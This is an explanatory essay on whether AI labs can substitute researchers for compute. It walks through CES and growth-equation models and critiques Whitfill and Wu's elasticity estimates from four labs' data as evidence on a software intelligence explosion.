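# Can AI labs substitute researchers for compute? Estimates from company data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek

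## The elasticity of substitution and why AI forecasters want to know it

AI companies improve their algorithms with two main inputs, researchers' work and the computing power used to run experiments. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. AI forecasters want to know its value for these two inputs because AI systems now do a growing share of the research, so the supply of research work may soon grow far faster than the supply of chips. If a lab suddenly had a thousand times more research labor but the same chips, its algorithms could improve anywhere from no faster to hundreds of times faster, depending on the elasticity.

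Full automation might increase the number of researchers roughly a thousandfold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many automated researchers a single company could run. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues take as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty in either direction. Frontier companies today employ thousands, so even the low end, two million, is roughly a thousand times their present staff. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top human researchers will cost about as much to run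 as current systems do, and it leaves no capacity for paying customers.

Research labor here means cognitive work by humans or machines, such as thinking of ideas, designing experiments and writing the code for them. Research compute is the computing power a lab spends on experiments, while training compute goes into the models it releases. Research labor and research compute together improve algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Measured by the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

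Once AI systems do the research, better algorithms also give a lab more or better researchers on the same chips. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) calls the possible result a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves algorithms, with no additional hardware. This acceleration could be very fast, because a lab can put a better model to work on its own research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centers take years to build. Skeptics object that if progress requires experiments, and experiments require chips that the lab does not have, the extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

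It is not obvious how far labor can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe intuitions on both sides. Researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully and choose better which ones to run, perhaps after trying an idea at small scale, so they need fewer. But someone eventually has to test whether the idea works, and the test may take a great deal of compute no matter how clever the researcher is.

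### The elasticity and the CES formula

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If salaries rise 10 percent relative to the price of compute, a lab that wants the same research done as cheaply as possible will shift toward compute. If σ is 2, the lab will use about 20 percent more compute per researcher, and salaries will take a smaller share of the budget because this shift is larger than the price change. If σ is 0.5, compute per researcher will rise by about 5 percent, and salaries will take a larger share.

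Inputs are gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, each input keeps a constant share of cost. A lab can still replace some compute with labor when the two are complements, for example at σ = 0.7. But each further replacement takes more labor than the last, and below some level of compute, no amount of labor can maintain output.

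To get from prices to the thousandfold question one needs a formula for how labor and compute combine. Davidson and Whitfill and Wu all use the CES production function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution), which has the same σ at every mix of inputs:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is research compute, L is research labor, and F is the effective research input they produce together. The parameter γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) is another way to express σ, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^γ × L^(1 − γ). Comparing sources requires checking which parameter each one quotes, because a ρ of −0.4 is equivalent to a σ of about 0.7.

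With equal weights (γ = 0.5) and units chosen so that labor and compute both start at 1, F also starts at 1. In the table, compute stays fixed while labor increases, first by a factor of 1,000 and then without limit.

| σ | ρ | Research input with 1,000 times the labor | Research input with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | −∞ | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
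| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 266 | no ceiling |

The row for σ = 0.5 is easy to check by hand. There ρ is −1, so F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or just under 2. Multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000 therefore about doubles the lab's research input.

When ρ is below 0, research input has a ceiling because L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows, so the formula approaches γ^(1/ρ) times K. With equal weights, unlimited labor therefore multiplies research input by at most 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 32 for ρ = −0.2 and a little under 6 for ρ = −0.4. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the labor term grows without bound and there is no ceiling. There is also no ceiling at σ = 1, but with equal weights research input then grows only as the square root of labor.

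Small differences in ρ near zero matter a good deal, and more so as labor grows. At ρ = −0.4, a thousandfold increase in labor already brings a lab most of the way to its ceiling of about 6. At ρ = −0.2, the same increase brings it to 10 out of a possible 32, and a millionfold increase brings it only to about 24. The weights also matter. Davidson assumes equal weights throughout for convenience. With two thirds of the weight on compute, the ceiling falls from 32 to about 8 at ρ = −0.2, and from about 6 to about 3 at ρ = −0.4.

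Davidson treats F as the pace of software progress, so a ceiling of 32 means progress at most 32 times as fast as today. This is a simplification, because some effort is lost when many researchers work in parallel. Whitfill and Wu allow for this loss by raising F to a further power, no greater than 1, and any power below 1 would lower the maximum speed. Whether progress keeps accelerating is a separate question, which also depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

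### A figure borrowed from manufacturing

The dispute over this parameter took shape in early 2025. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organization that collects data on AI development, had earlier given roughly even odds to a "software-only singularity", their name for the same feedback loop, assuming that researcher effort was the only input to research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argued that this assumption was most likely false. They thought it more plausible that research progress depends on both cognitive effort and data from experiments, and that the two are partly complementary.

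As part of their evidence, they noted that AI had seen both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress of any software field, each at roughly three- to fourfold a year. That suggests compute matters for progress, though they granted that it cannot show how strongly compute complements researchers. They also pointed out that programmers' libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment had already automated much of research without setting off an explosion. They acknowledged that this bears more on how research tasks depend on one another than on the trade-off between researchers and experiments.

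How long a software-driven acceleration could last would depend on the strength of the complementarity, but for AI research Epoch AI found "no good estimate of this key parameter that we know about". It used an estimate from manufacturing instead. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in US manufacturing at about 0.7, stable since 1970. The estimate was built up from data on individual plants and counted both substitution inside plants and the movement of production between them. With an elasticity that low, Epoch AI concluded, a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

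A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about 5. (Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets 6.) Davidson says he is not sure where Epoch AI's claim of less than a tenfold improvement comes from, and it does not follow from the ceiling alone. The ceiling limits how fast algorithms improve, whereas the claim is about how much they improve before the acceleration ends. A lab moving at five times today's speed would eventually pass a tenfold improvement. Epoch AI's conclusion also requires that ideas get harder to find, and at a rate that brings the speed back down, which is how Forethought reconstructs the argument.

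Oberfield and Raval (2021) published the study in *Econometrica* under the same title, with a slightly lower manufacturing estimate of 0.5 to 0.7. They also reported that the elasticity had declined slightly since 1970. Taken at face value, the revision strengthens the objection, because the ceiling now lies between 2 and 5.

However, this estimate probably should not be taken at face value, because it concerns workers and capital in factories and does not show that research scientists and AI chips combine in the same way. Epoch AI presented it as one example from a part of the economy where data exist. It conceded that all its evidence was of low quality and that σ in AI research might be 1 or higher. It concluded that, without better evidence, one should by default treat a software-only singularity as unlikely. Davidson used a wider range, having heard that economists' estimates of ρ run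 from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to about 100. He guessed that ρ for AI research is between −0.2 and 0, higher than nearly all of those estimates, for reasons specific to how AI experiments work.

### The estimates from AI labs

By the spring of 2025, both sides' arguments relied on a parameter that nobody had measured in the AI industry. Parker Whitfill, then at MIT, and Cheryl Wu, at Yale, tried to measure it in a paper dated August 2025. They used yearly figures from between 2014 and 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and inferred σ from how the labs' mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries.

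Epoch AI's main connection to the paper is that its databases supplied the figures for training compute and the rental price of AI chips. Whitfill later wrote an article for Epoch AI with Anson Ho, a researcher there, titled *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). They ask a version of the same practical question, about a million AIs that each surpass the best human researchers, and attribute experts' wide disagreement over the answer to weak data and doubtful models.

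Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58 when they combined labor with total research compute (the compute specification), and a σ of −0.10 when they combined labor with the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest training runs (the frontier-experiments specification). σ cannot be negative in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so they take this to mean that labor and near-frontier experiments are close to perfect complements.

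In the equal-weights example, a thousandfold increase in labor would multiply research input by about 330 if σ were 2.58, but would not increase it at all if σ were zero and the number of near-frontier experiments stayed the same. Data from the same four companies thus give opposite answers to the practical question, and which is right depends largely on whether useful experiments must grow along with the models.

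Later work has not settled that. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues cited the paper in calling the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They added that low-compute experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, although researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. Whitfill, by then at the AI evaluation organization METR, and Wu co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with Cunningham and others. It describes the 2025 findings as "inconclusive".

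## Theory: when substitutability decides whether progress accelerates

The CES formula alone doesn't show whether progress keeps accelerating, so Whitfill and Wu build it into an equation for growth over time. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below 1. Tom Davidson then pointed out a gap in the argument, and Whitfill largely accepted his correction. In the corrected argument, σ still matters, but mainly when better algorithms do more for AI researchers than for experiments.

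### The growth equation

In Whitfill and Wu's equation, algorithmic efficiency A grows as follows:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

The left side is how much A rises per unit of time. F is the research input from the CES formula, which combines research compute K with research labor L. θ (theta) is a fixed productivity factor that affects the speed of progress but not whether it accelerates.

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, sets the penalty for working in parallel. At λ = 0.6, doubling research input makes progress only about 52 percent faster.

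The exponent φ (phi) captures how past progress affects new progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A as θ × A^(φ − 1) × F^λ. When φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and a lab with constant research input makes smaller and smaller percentage gains. At φ = 0.5, for example, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples. When φ is above 1, ideas get easier to find, and growth speeds up even if the lab adds no researchers or chips.

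AI enters the equation through labor. Whitfill and Wu suppose that at some date a lab obtains an AI that can fully replace a human researcher, and that one copy takes an amount c of compute to run. If the lab has inference compute I (computing power for running models, as opposed to training them), it can run A × I / c copies, since better algorithms make each copy cheaper. Research labor is then

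L = H + A × I / c

where H is the number of human researchers. Everything except A stays fixed, because the question is whether software alone can sustain the acceleration. Doubling A now doubles the number of AI researchers.

An explosion in A therefore means an explosion in the number of AI researchers that a lab can run. Those researchers would also become more intelligent only if intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute grows, an assumption Whitfill and Wu mention in a footnote. In the model, all researchers have the same skill and speed.

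### The conditions for an explosion

Once AI researchers vastly outnumber humans, the right side of the growth equation is roughly proportional to A raised to some power p. As A rises, its growth rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1 (exponential growth), and rises if p is above 1. In the last case, A reaches infinity in finite time. No real quantity does that, so the result is best read as acceleration that continues until something outside the model stops it.

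What p is depends on σ, because σ determines how F responds to a growing supply of labor:

- When σ is below 1, F has a ceiling that research compute sets. More AI researchers eventually add nothing, so F stops growing and p is just φ. An explosion requires φ > 1.
- When σ equals 1, F is K^γ × L^(1 − γ). Labor grows in proportion to A, so F^λ grows as A^((1 − γ)λ). An explosion requires φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1.
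- When σ is above 1, labor can carry the research by itself, so F eventually grows in proportion to A. An explosion requires φ + λ > 1.

This example uses φ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and a weight on compute of γ = 0.67. These values are not estimates. They only show how the same assumptions about ideas and parallel work lead to opposite outcomes depending on substitutability.

| σ | Value of p in the illustration | Growth rate of A after A has risen tenfold | Outcome |
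|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.5 | 32% of what it was | Slows down |
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.6 = 0.70 | 50% of what it was | Slows down |
| Above 1 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | 126% of what it was | Accelerates |

When σ is above 1, each doubling of A in the illustration takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. When σ equals 1, an explosion would require a weight on compute below about one sixth.

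The condition φ + λ > 1 is often written as λ/(1 − φ) > 1. The ratio on the left, which economists call the return to research, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research input. In the illustration it is 1.2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains the intuition that if doubling research effort more than doubles automated labor, the result is more than enough for the next doubling of effort. Whitfill and Wu consider the evidence on this ratio imperfect and mixed, so an explosion remains possible if σ is above 1.

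If σ is below 1, they consider an explosion fairly implausible because it would require φ above 1. With φ that high, a constant staff of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that the equivalent of φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research effort.

These conditions describe the long run, and progress can accelerate considerably before then. At any moment the exponent p equals φ + λs, where s is the percentage by which research input rises when labor rises by one percent. Suppose φ is 0.7, λ is 0.6, and s starts at two thirds. Then p starts at 1.1 and progress accelerates. If σ is below 1, s falls as AI labor grows, and the acceleration ends when s reaches one half. This takes a 32-fold increase in labor at ρ = −0.2 (a σ of 0.83), but less than a sixfold increase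 at ρ = −0.4. So in the first case a lab could improve its algorithms about thirtyfold while progress kept speeding up, even though σ is below 1 and the condition for an explosion fails. Cunningham and colleagues point out that acceleration now does not imply acceleration forever, and that even temporary acceleration would be notable.

σ might also change over time. Whitfill, replying to comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he and Wu first posted the analysis, agreed that it could fall as the industry grows. Progress might then take off for a while and fizzle once σ dropped below 1.

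The assumption that AI can fully replace researchers also matters. Whitfill gave an example in which humans and AI systems combine in Cobb-Douglas form, with AI doing a share m of the labor tasks. When σ is above 1, the condition then changes from φ + λ > 1 to φ + mλ > 1, and with the numbers in the illustration, m would have to exceed five sixths. He offered this only as an example, since nobody knows the true form. If only humans can do some essential tasks, those tasks will always limit progress.

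### Better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

In the equation above, a better algorithm lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it does not let the lab run more experiments. Davidson objected to this asymmetry on the forum. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab should be able to run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. A should therefore multiply both inputs:

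dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(A × K, A × I / c)^λ

Whitfill and Wu assume that F has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles research input. This holds for every value of σ. It follows that F(A × K, A × I / c) equals A × F(K, I / c), and the growth equation becomes

dA/dt = θ × A^(φ + λ) × F(K, I / c)^λ

The last factor is constant because the lab has a fixed number of chips. An explosion therefore requires φ + λ > 1 whatever σ is. (Davidson wrote the condition as φ > 0, which is equivalent when λ = 1.) In the illustration, p is now 1.1 in every row of the table, even if labor and experiments are perfect complements. One complement holds back the other only when it grows more slowly, and here they grow together.

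The skeptics are still right that a lab with a sudden thousandfold increase in labor would face the ceilings in the CES table, because its experiments would not yet need less compute. Those ceilings rise only as the algorithms improve. Davidson's argument shows that "progress must fizzle" does not follow from "extra labor helps little today".

It does require the less certain assumption that algorithmic progress helps experiments as much as it helps AI researchers. When an experiment tests a small change to a model's architecture or data, the compute it needs should fall roughly in step with that of training in general. But many experiments consist mostly of training, whereas AI researchers run on inference, and an efficiency gain in one may not carry over to the other. Whitfill thought the assumption "pretty reasonable" but worth discussing. Davidson did not expect the two kinds of efficiency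 to improve at the same rate, and proposed a version of the model that treats them separately.

In that version, A_exp is the efficiency of experiments and A_cog is the efficiency of cognitive labor. Both draw on the same research input, F(A_exp × K, A_cog × I), but each has its own φ. Whitfill worked out the conditions, assuming that λ and σ are the same for both. If σ is below 1, the slower of the two holds research back, and A_cog explodes only if φ_exp + λ and φ_cog + λ are both above 1, except in the unlikely case that φ_cog is above 1 even without adding λ. If σ is above 1, the faster one can make up for the slower, so only one of the sums needs to exceed 1.

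Suppose λ is 0.6, φ_cog is 0.5 and φ_exp is 0.3. Then λ + φ is 1.1 for cognitive labor and 0.9 for experiments. With σ above 1, AI labor keeps accelerating and raises the efficiency of experiments too. With σ below 1, experiments cannot keep pace and progress slows. But if both φ_cog and φ_exp were 0.5, there would be an explosion whether σ was above or below 1, and if both were 0.3, there would be none in either case. So σ decides the outcome only when returns are high enough for one kind of efficiency and too low for the other.

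Whitfill conceded that if returns are high enough in every part of the research process, an explosion follows regardless of σ, and wrote, "This is an update for me". The August 2025 paper thanks the forum's commenters but keeps the original three conditions, so someone who reads only the paper will think σ is more decisive than Whitfill, one of its authors, came to believe.

There is some reason to expect experiments to lag. Cunningham and colleagues argue that AI will probably speed up algorithmic work most where results are easy to verify, such as making inference more efficient, as opposed to designing new architectures. More efficient inference would let a lab run more AI researchers but would do less for experiments that consist of training. Some of these gains also have low limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

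### When experiments have to match the frontier

Whitfill's concession applies to the compute specification. He replied that the frontier-experiments specification is different, because there the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments:

E = x × K / T

T is the compute the lab uses to train its models. The factor x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the largest, x is 1,000.

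Better algorithms raise the effective amount of research compute to A × K, but they also raise effective training compute to A × T. The A in the numerator cancels the A in the denominator, so E does not change. Suppose that a lab has just enough research compute for one full-scale experiment, and that its algorithms then become ten times as efficient. If it trains its next model on the same number of chips, that model will use ten times as much effective compute. A full-scale experiment for the new model will again take all of the lab's research compute, so the lab can still run only one, even though it has better models and more AI researchers.

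Because E stays fixed while labor grows, the original conditions apply again, including the requirement that φ exceed 1 if σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ in this specification was also about zero. The data thus suggest that researchers and compute are strong complements in the version of the model where Davidson's objection is weakest.

However, a lab does not have to keep training larger models. Whitfill suggested this in a footnote to his reply, but said he needed to think more about it. Davidson agreed that, at least for a while, a lab could train models of a fixed capability with less and less compute. In the example, a tenfold gain in efficiency would then cut the compute needed for a full-scale experiment to a tenth, and the lab could run ten. A would again multiply both inputs, and the condition would go back to φ + λ > 1.

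The lab would get an explosion in efficiency, with more and more copies of AI researchers that are no more capable than before. Davidson answers that the lab could later use this enormous workforce to develop superintelligence quickly, or train its much more efficient algorithms on far more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* supports part of this reasoning. In its model, efficiency gains add AI labor, much as population growth adds human labor, while capability gains add none. Without efficiency gains, the number of automated researchers is fixed, and a fixed number cannot sustain even exponential growth when ideas keep getting harder to find.

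But the same model can also fail in the other direction if capability lags behind, because the set of tasks that only humans can do then shrinks too slowly and humans become the limiting factor. Freezing the frontier therefore seems to work only if the frozen AI model can already do everything that research requires. Whitfill and Wu assume this by letting AI fully replace researchers, but a real lab could want to freeze before it has such a model.

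Labs might also get around the bottleneck by learning more from small runs. Whitfill and Wu point out that x does not affect the conditions as long as it is fixed, which it would be if AI systems extrapolate no better than humans. But if more capable AI researchers could extrapolate better, x would rise along with A, and the supply of useful experiments would grow even at a lab that kept pushing the frontier.

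### A formula for one period

Another objection, from 2026, is to using CES in this debate at all. CES describes how inputs combine into output at a single point in time, whereas in an explosion, today's ideas make tomorrow's inputs more productive. A low ρ alone is therefore not enough to determine whether progress will accelerate.

This is correct, but it hardly counts against Whitfill and Wu, whose growth equation already includes that process. The alternative equation that accompanies the objection multiplies compute and labor, each raised to a constant power. This is the Cobb-Douglas form, which also makes an assumption about substitutability, namely that σ equals 1.

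A useful feature of the alternative is its separate parameter, a, for how strongly better algorithms raise effective research compute. Effective research compute is then A^a × K, while AI labor still grows in proportion to A. At a = 0, better algorithms don't help experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's original equation or at a lab that keeps moving its frontier. At a = 1, they help experiments as much as labor, as Davidson argued. Putting this into the CES formula gives p = φ + λa when σ is below 1, p = φ + λ(1 − γ + γa) when σ equals 1, and p = φ + λ when σ is above 1.

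With the numbers from the illustration, an explosion requires a above 0.83 if σ is below 1, and above 0.75 if σ equals 1. If σ is above 1, an explosion happens at any a. For these numbers, then, it matters a lot whether σ is above 1, but little whether it is 1 or well below 1, because in either of those last two cases experiments must gain most of what labor gains. An estimate of σ is hard to use without some idea of a, which does not appear in any of the conditions in the 2025 paper.

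Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, take a more general approach. They ask by what percentage the pace of algorithmic improvement rises when A rises by one percent, counting every path through which A feeds back into research. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1. This total is the exponent p, defined without assuming CES or any other formula. σ is still one of the factors that determine how fast the total falls when experiments become scarce. They think it may be possible to measure the feedback directly, without first understanding how humans, AI systems and experiments combine.

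All of these models hold hardware fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, let it vary and add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. They find that growth can still become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation of tasks advances fast enough. This differs from a software intelligence explosion, which would occur with hardware held fixed.

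### Limits on parallel work

Even if σ is high, or algorithms help both inputs equally, a lab may be unable to use so many researchers at once. The growth equation accounts for this only through λ, which sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. At λ = 0.6, a thousandfold increase in research input makes progress about 63 times as fast, and a millionfold increase makes it about 4,000 times as fast.

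In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, carry out and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the standard model, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as software for running teams of AI agents. The scarcer of the raw research inputs and this technology limits progress at any given time.

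AI research has at least two such limits. First, some computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones to finish. More compute lets a lab run more experiments at once, but only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten each one. Second, researchers must avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine their findings, which gets harder when there are a million researchers.

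What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with research inputs, the usual conditions for an explosion still apply. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology the research is meant to advance, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. So in Trammell's model with fixed inputs, φ + λ > 1 is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

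*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies a related limit, which is the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if this delay shrinks rapidly toward zero. Otherwise, progress may still be faster than exponential. The growth equation omits the delay because it assumes every gain in A immediately becomes additional labor.

No one knows how tight these limits are. Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually mattered more, and that automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. This could cause a large but limited one-time jump in the number of researchers that can usefully work together. Trammell still expects automating research to produce a technological explosion, but regards the usual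 evidence for one, especially for its timing, as incomplete.

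## The company data and how substitutability is inferred from it

Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what the four labs bought as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, without measuring how much research the labs produced. The two inputs are probably substitutes if labs responded by buying much more compute per employee, and probably complements if they hardly changed the mix.

This approach avoids measuring algorithmic progress inside secretive companies, but it assumes that each lab chose the mix of staff and compute that minimized its costs at the prices of the time. It also requires yearly figures on staff, pay, compute and compute prices, most of which the labs do not publish.

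### From purchases to σ

A lab has to decide how much to spend on research, on training the models it releases and on running them for customers. Whitfill and Wu split this into two decisions. In the first, which they leave unmodeled, the lab looks ahead and chooses its training compute, its inference compute and a target for research input, F̄. In the second, it looks for the cheapest way to reach that target this year:

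minimize wH + rK, subject to F(K, H) = F̄

Here w is the average yearly pay of an employee, r is the price of a unit of compute, H is the number of employees and K is research compute. H replaces research labor L on the assumption that AI systems did none of the research before 2025.

At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on staff adds as much research input as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise the lab could move a dollar from one to the other and get more research for the same money. So the marginal products of the two inputs must have the same ratio as their prices. With the CES formula this gives

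[(1 − γ)/γ] × (K/H)^(1/σ) = w/r

Taking logarithms and solving for compute per employee gives the first regression equation:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)) + σ ln(w/r)

The first term on the right is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line relating the log of compute per employee to the log of the relative price. If pay rises tenfold relative to the price of compute, σ is 2 when compute per employee rises a hundredfold and 0.5 when it rises about threefold.

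The target F̄ and the growth equation's θ, φ and λ all drop out of this equation, so one can estimate σ without knowing how quickly ideas get harder to find. But the equation cannot show whether the purchases led to better algorithms. If a lab bought compute for reasons unrelated to price, the regression would still treat the purchase as a response to price.

Whitfill and Wu include firm fixed effects, which give each lab its own constant to account for lasting differences between labs. For example, Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. If that gap has been stable, it doesn't bias the estimate of σ, which comes entirely from changes within each lab over time.

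There is no similar constant for each year. Compute got cheaper for all four labs over the same decade, so the relative price mostly moves in one direction. Any other steady change over those years, in the industry or in the quality of the data, can therefore look like a response to prices. Most of the doubts about the individual variables arise from this problem.

The paper gives the example of AI researchers becoming more productive, which might lead labs to both pay them more and give each of them more compute. Pay and compute per employee would then rise together even if no lab were replacing one input with the other. To deal with this, Whitfill and Wu also run a version with an instrumental variable, the local wage for skilled workers adjusted for exchange rates. This version uses only the part of the relative price that moves with the local wage, which should affect what a lab has to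 pay but not how its research works. However, local wages also tend to rise over time, so this version may not fully separate the effect of prices from that of other trends.

### Pricing experiments instead of compute

The frontier-experiments specification applies the same reasoning to the number of near-frontier experiments, E = xK/T, where T is training compute and x reflects how well researchers extrapolate from small runs. One such experiment takes T/x units of compute and so costs rT/x. Replacing K with E and r with rT/x in the first equation gives

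ln(E/H) = σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)) + σ ln(wx/(rT))

Since E is itself xK/T, one can rewrite this in terms of research compute per employee:

ln(K/H) = [σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)) − (1 − σ) ln x] + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T

The part in square brackets is again a constant, as long as x does not change. If researchers got better at extrapolating during the decade, that improvement ends up in the error term.

The only new variable is training compute, whose coefficient is 1 − σ. If σ is 0, the coefficient is 1, and a lab that doubles the size of its training runs has to double its research compute per employee, whatever the prices. If σ is 1, training compute drops out and the two regressions are identical. If σ is above 1, the coefficient is negative, because larger models make each experiment more expensive and the lab shifts toward staff.

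According to the model, the coefficients on the relative price and on training compute should add up to 1. Whitfill and Wu estimate both coefficients without imposing this constraint and take the one on the relative price as their estimate of σ.

### The labs and years

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Counting one observation per lab per year gives 11 + 9 + 3 + 2 = 25, but the paper's main results table lists 27.

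The smaller samples in the appendix help locate the other two observations. The sample from 2020 onward has 16 observations, where the stated years would give 15, so one of the two is from 2020 or later and the other is from before. The earlier one is most likely from OpenAI, since the DeepMind sample has the expected 11 observations and neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek existed before 2020. Whitfill and Wu do not explain the difference. The discrepancy is minor, though two observations are 7 percent of the total.

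DeepMind and OpenAI account for at least 20 of the observations. Anthropic and DeepSeek have only two or three years of data each, which is too little to show much about how a lab responds to prices over time.

### Staff, pay and prices

Headcounts come from PitchBook, a company that sells data on private firms, and are available about once a year. They cover all employees, from research scientists to sales staff. Whitfill and Wu note that this would not bias the results if the ratio of research staff to other staff stayed constant.

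The share of researchers on OpenAI's staff probably changed between 2016, when OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab, and 2024, when it was selling a product with a mass audience. If that share fell while compute was getting cheaper, compute per researcher rose faster than compute per employee, and the estimate of σ in the first regression is too low. Cunningham and colleagues list the same weakness in today's staff data and ask labs to publish counts that separate researchers from engineers and senior from junior staff.

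For a fast-growing lab, the month of the headcount also matters. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that within a year Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees and OpenAI from 375 to 770. A count from early in such a year would be too low by a factor of two or more by the end.

The best pay data come from company accounts. Whitfill and Wu divided total staff spending by headcount to get average pay at DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, when it published accounts as a nonprofit. These 13 observations make up about half of the pay data. For the rest, they used job postings, news reports and salary websites such as Glassdoor, levels.fyi and the Chinese site BOSS Zhipin. They looked for the salary of a mid-level research scientist and assumed salaries make up 40 percent of total compensation.

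An error in the 40 percent figure would not bias the estimate of σ if the true share has been constant. But a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that AI companies pay their employees mainly in equity, which had become hundreds of times more valuable since 2017. If total pay rose faster than salaries, the price of researchers relative to compute rose more than the data show. The regression would then relate the growth in compute per employee to too small a change in relative prices, making the estimate of σ too high.

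OpenAI's pay series also changes method in 2019, from an average over all staff to an estimate for one kind of researcher. A fixed effect cannot correct for a break within a single company.

Whitfill and Wu estimate the price of compute from Epoch AI's data on rental prices for GPUs, the chips on which most labs train their models. They match each lab with its cloud provider, such as OpenAI with Microsoft Azure, and guess which chips the lab used each year, such as Nvidia's A100 in 2022 and its successor, the H100, in 2024. They then divide the rental price by the chip's speed to get a price per FLOP (floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic).

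Many labs buy chips instead of renting them. In a competitive market, owning a chip for an hour would cost the same as renting it. Nvidia's dominance means the market is not competitive, but Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work by Epoch AI in which prices based on ownership costs and prices based on rents were fairly similar. DeepMind relies largely on chips that its parent company, Google, designs for itself, so market rents may be a poor guide to what those chips cost Google.

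### Training compute and the one-third assumption

Whitfill and Wu estimate a lab's training compute for a given year by adding up Epoch AI's estimates for all of its notable models that year. If the lab released no major model that year, they repeat the previous year's figure. This method leaves out models that were never released and can put a training run in the wrong year. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, then its most expensive model, from about May to September 2024. OpenAI released it in February 2025, after the data end, so the lab's biggest training run of 2024 is probably missing from the 2024 figure.

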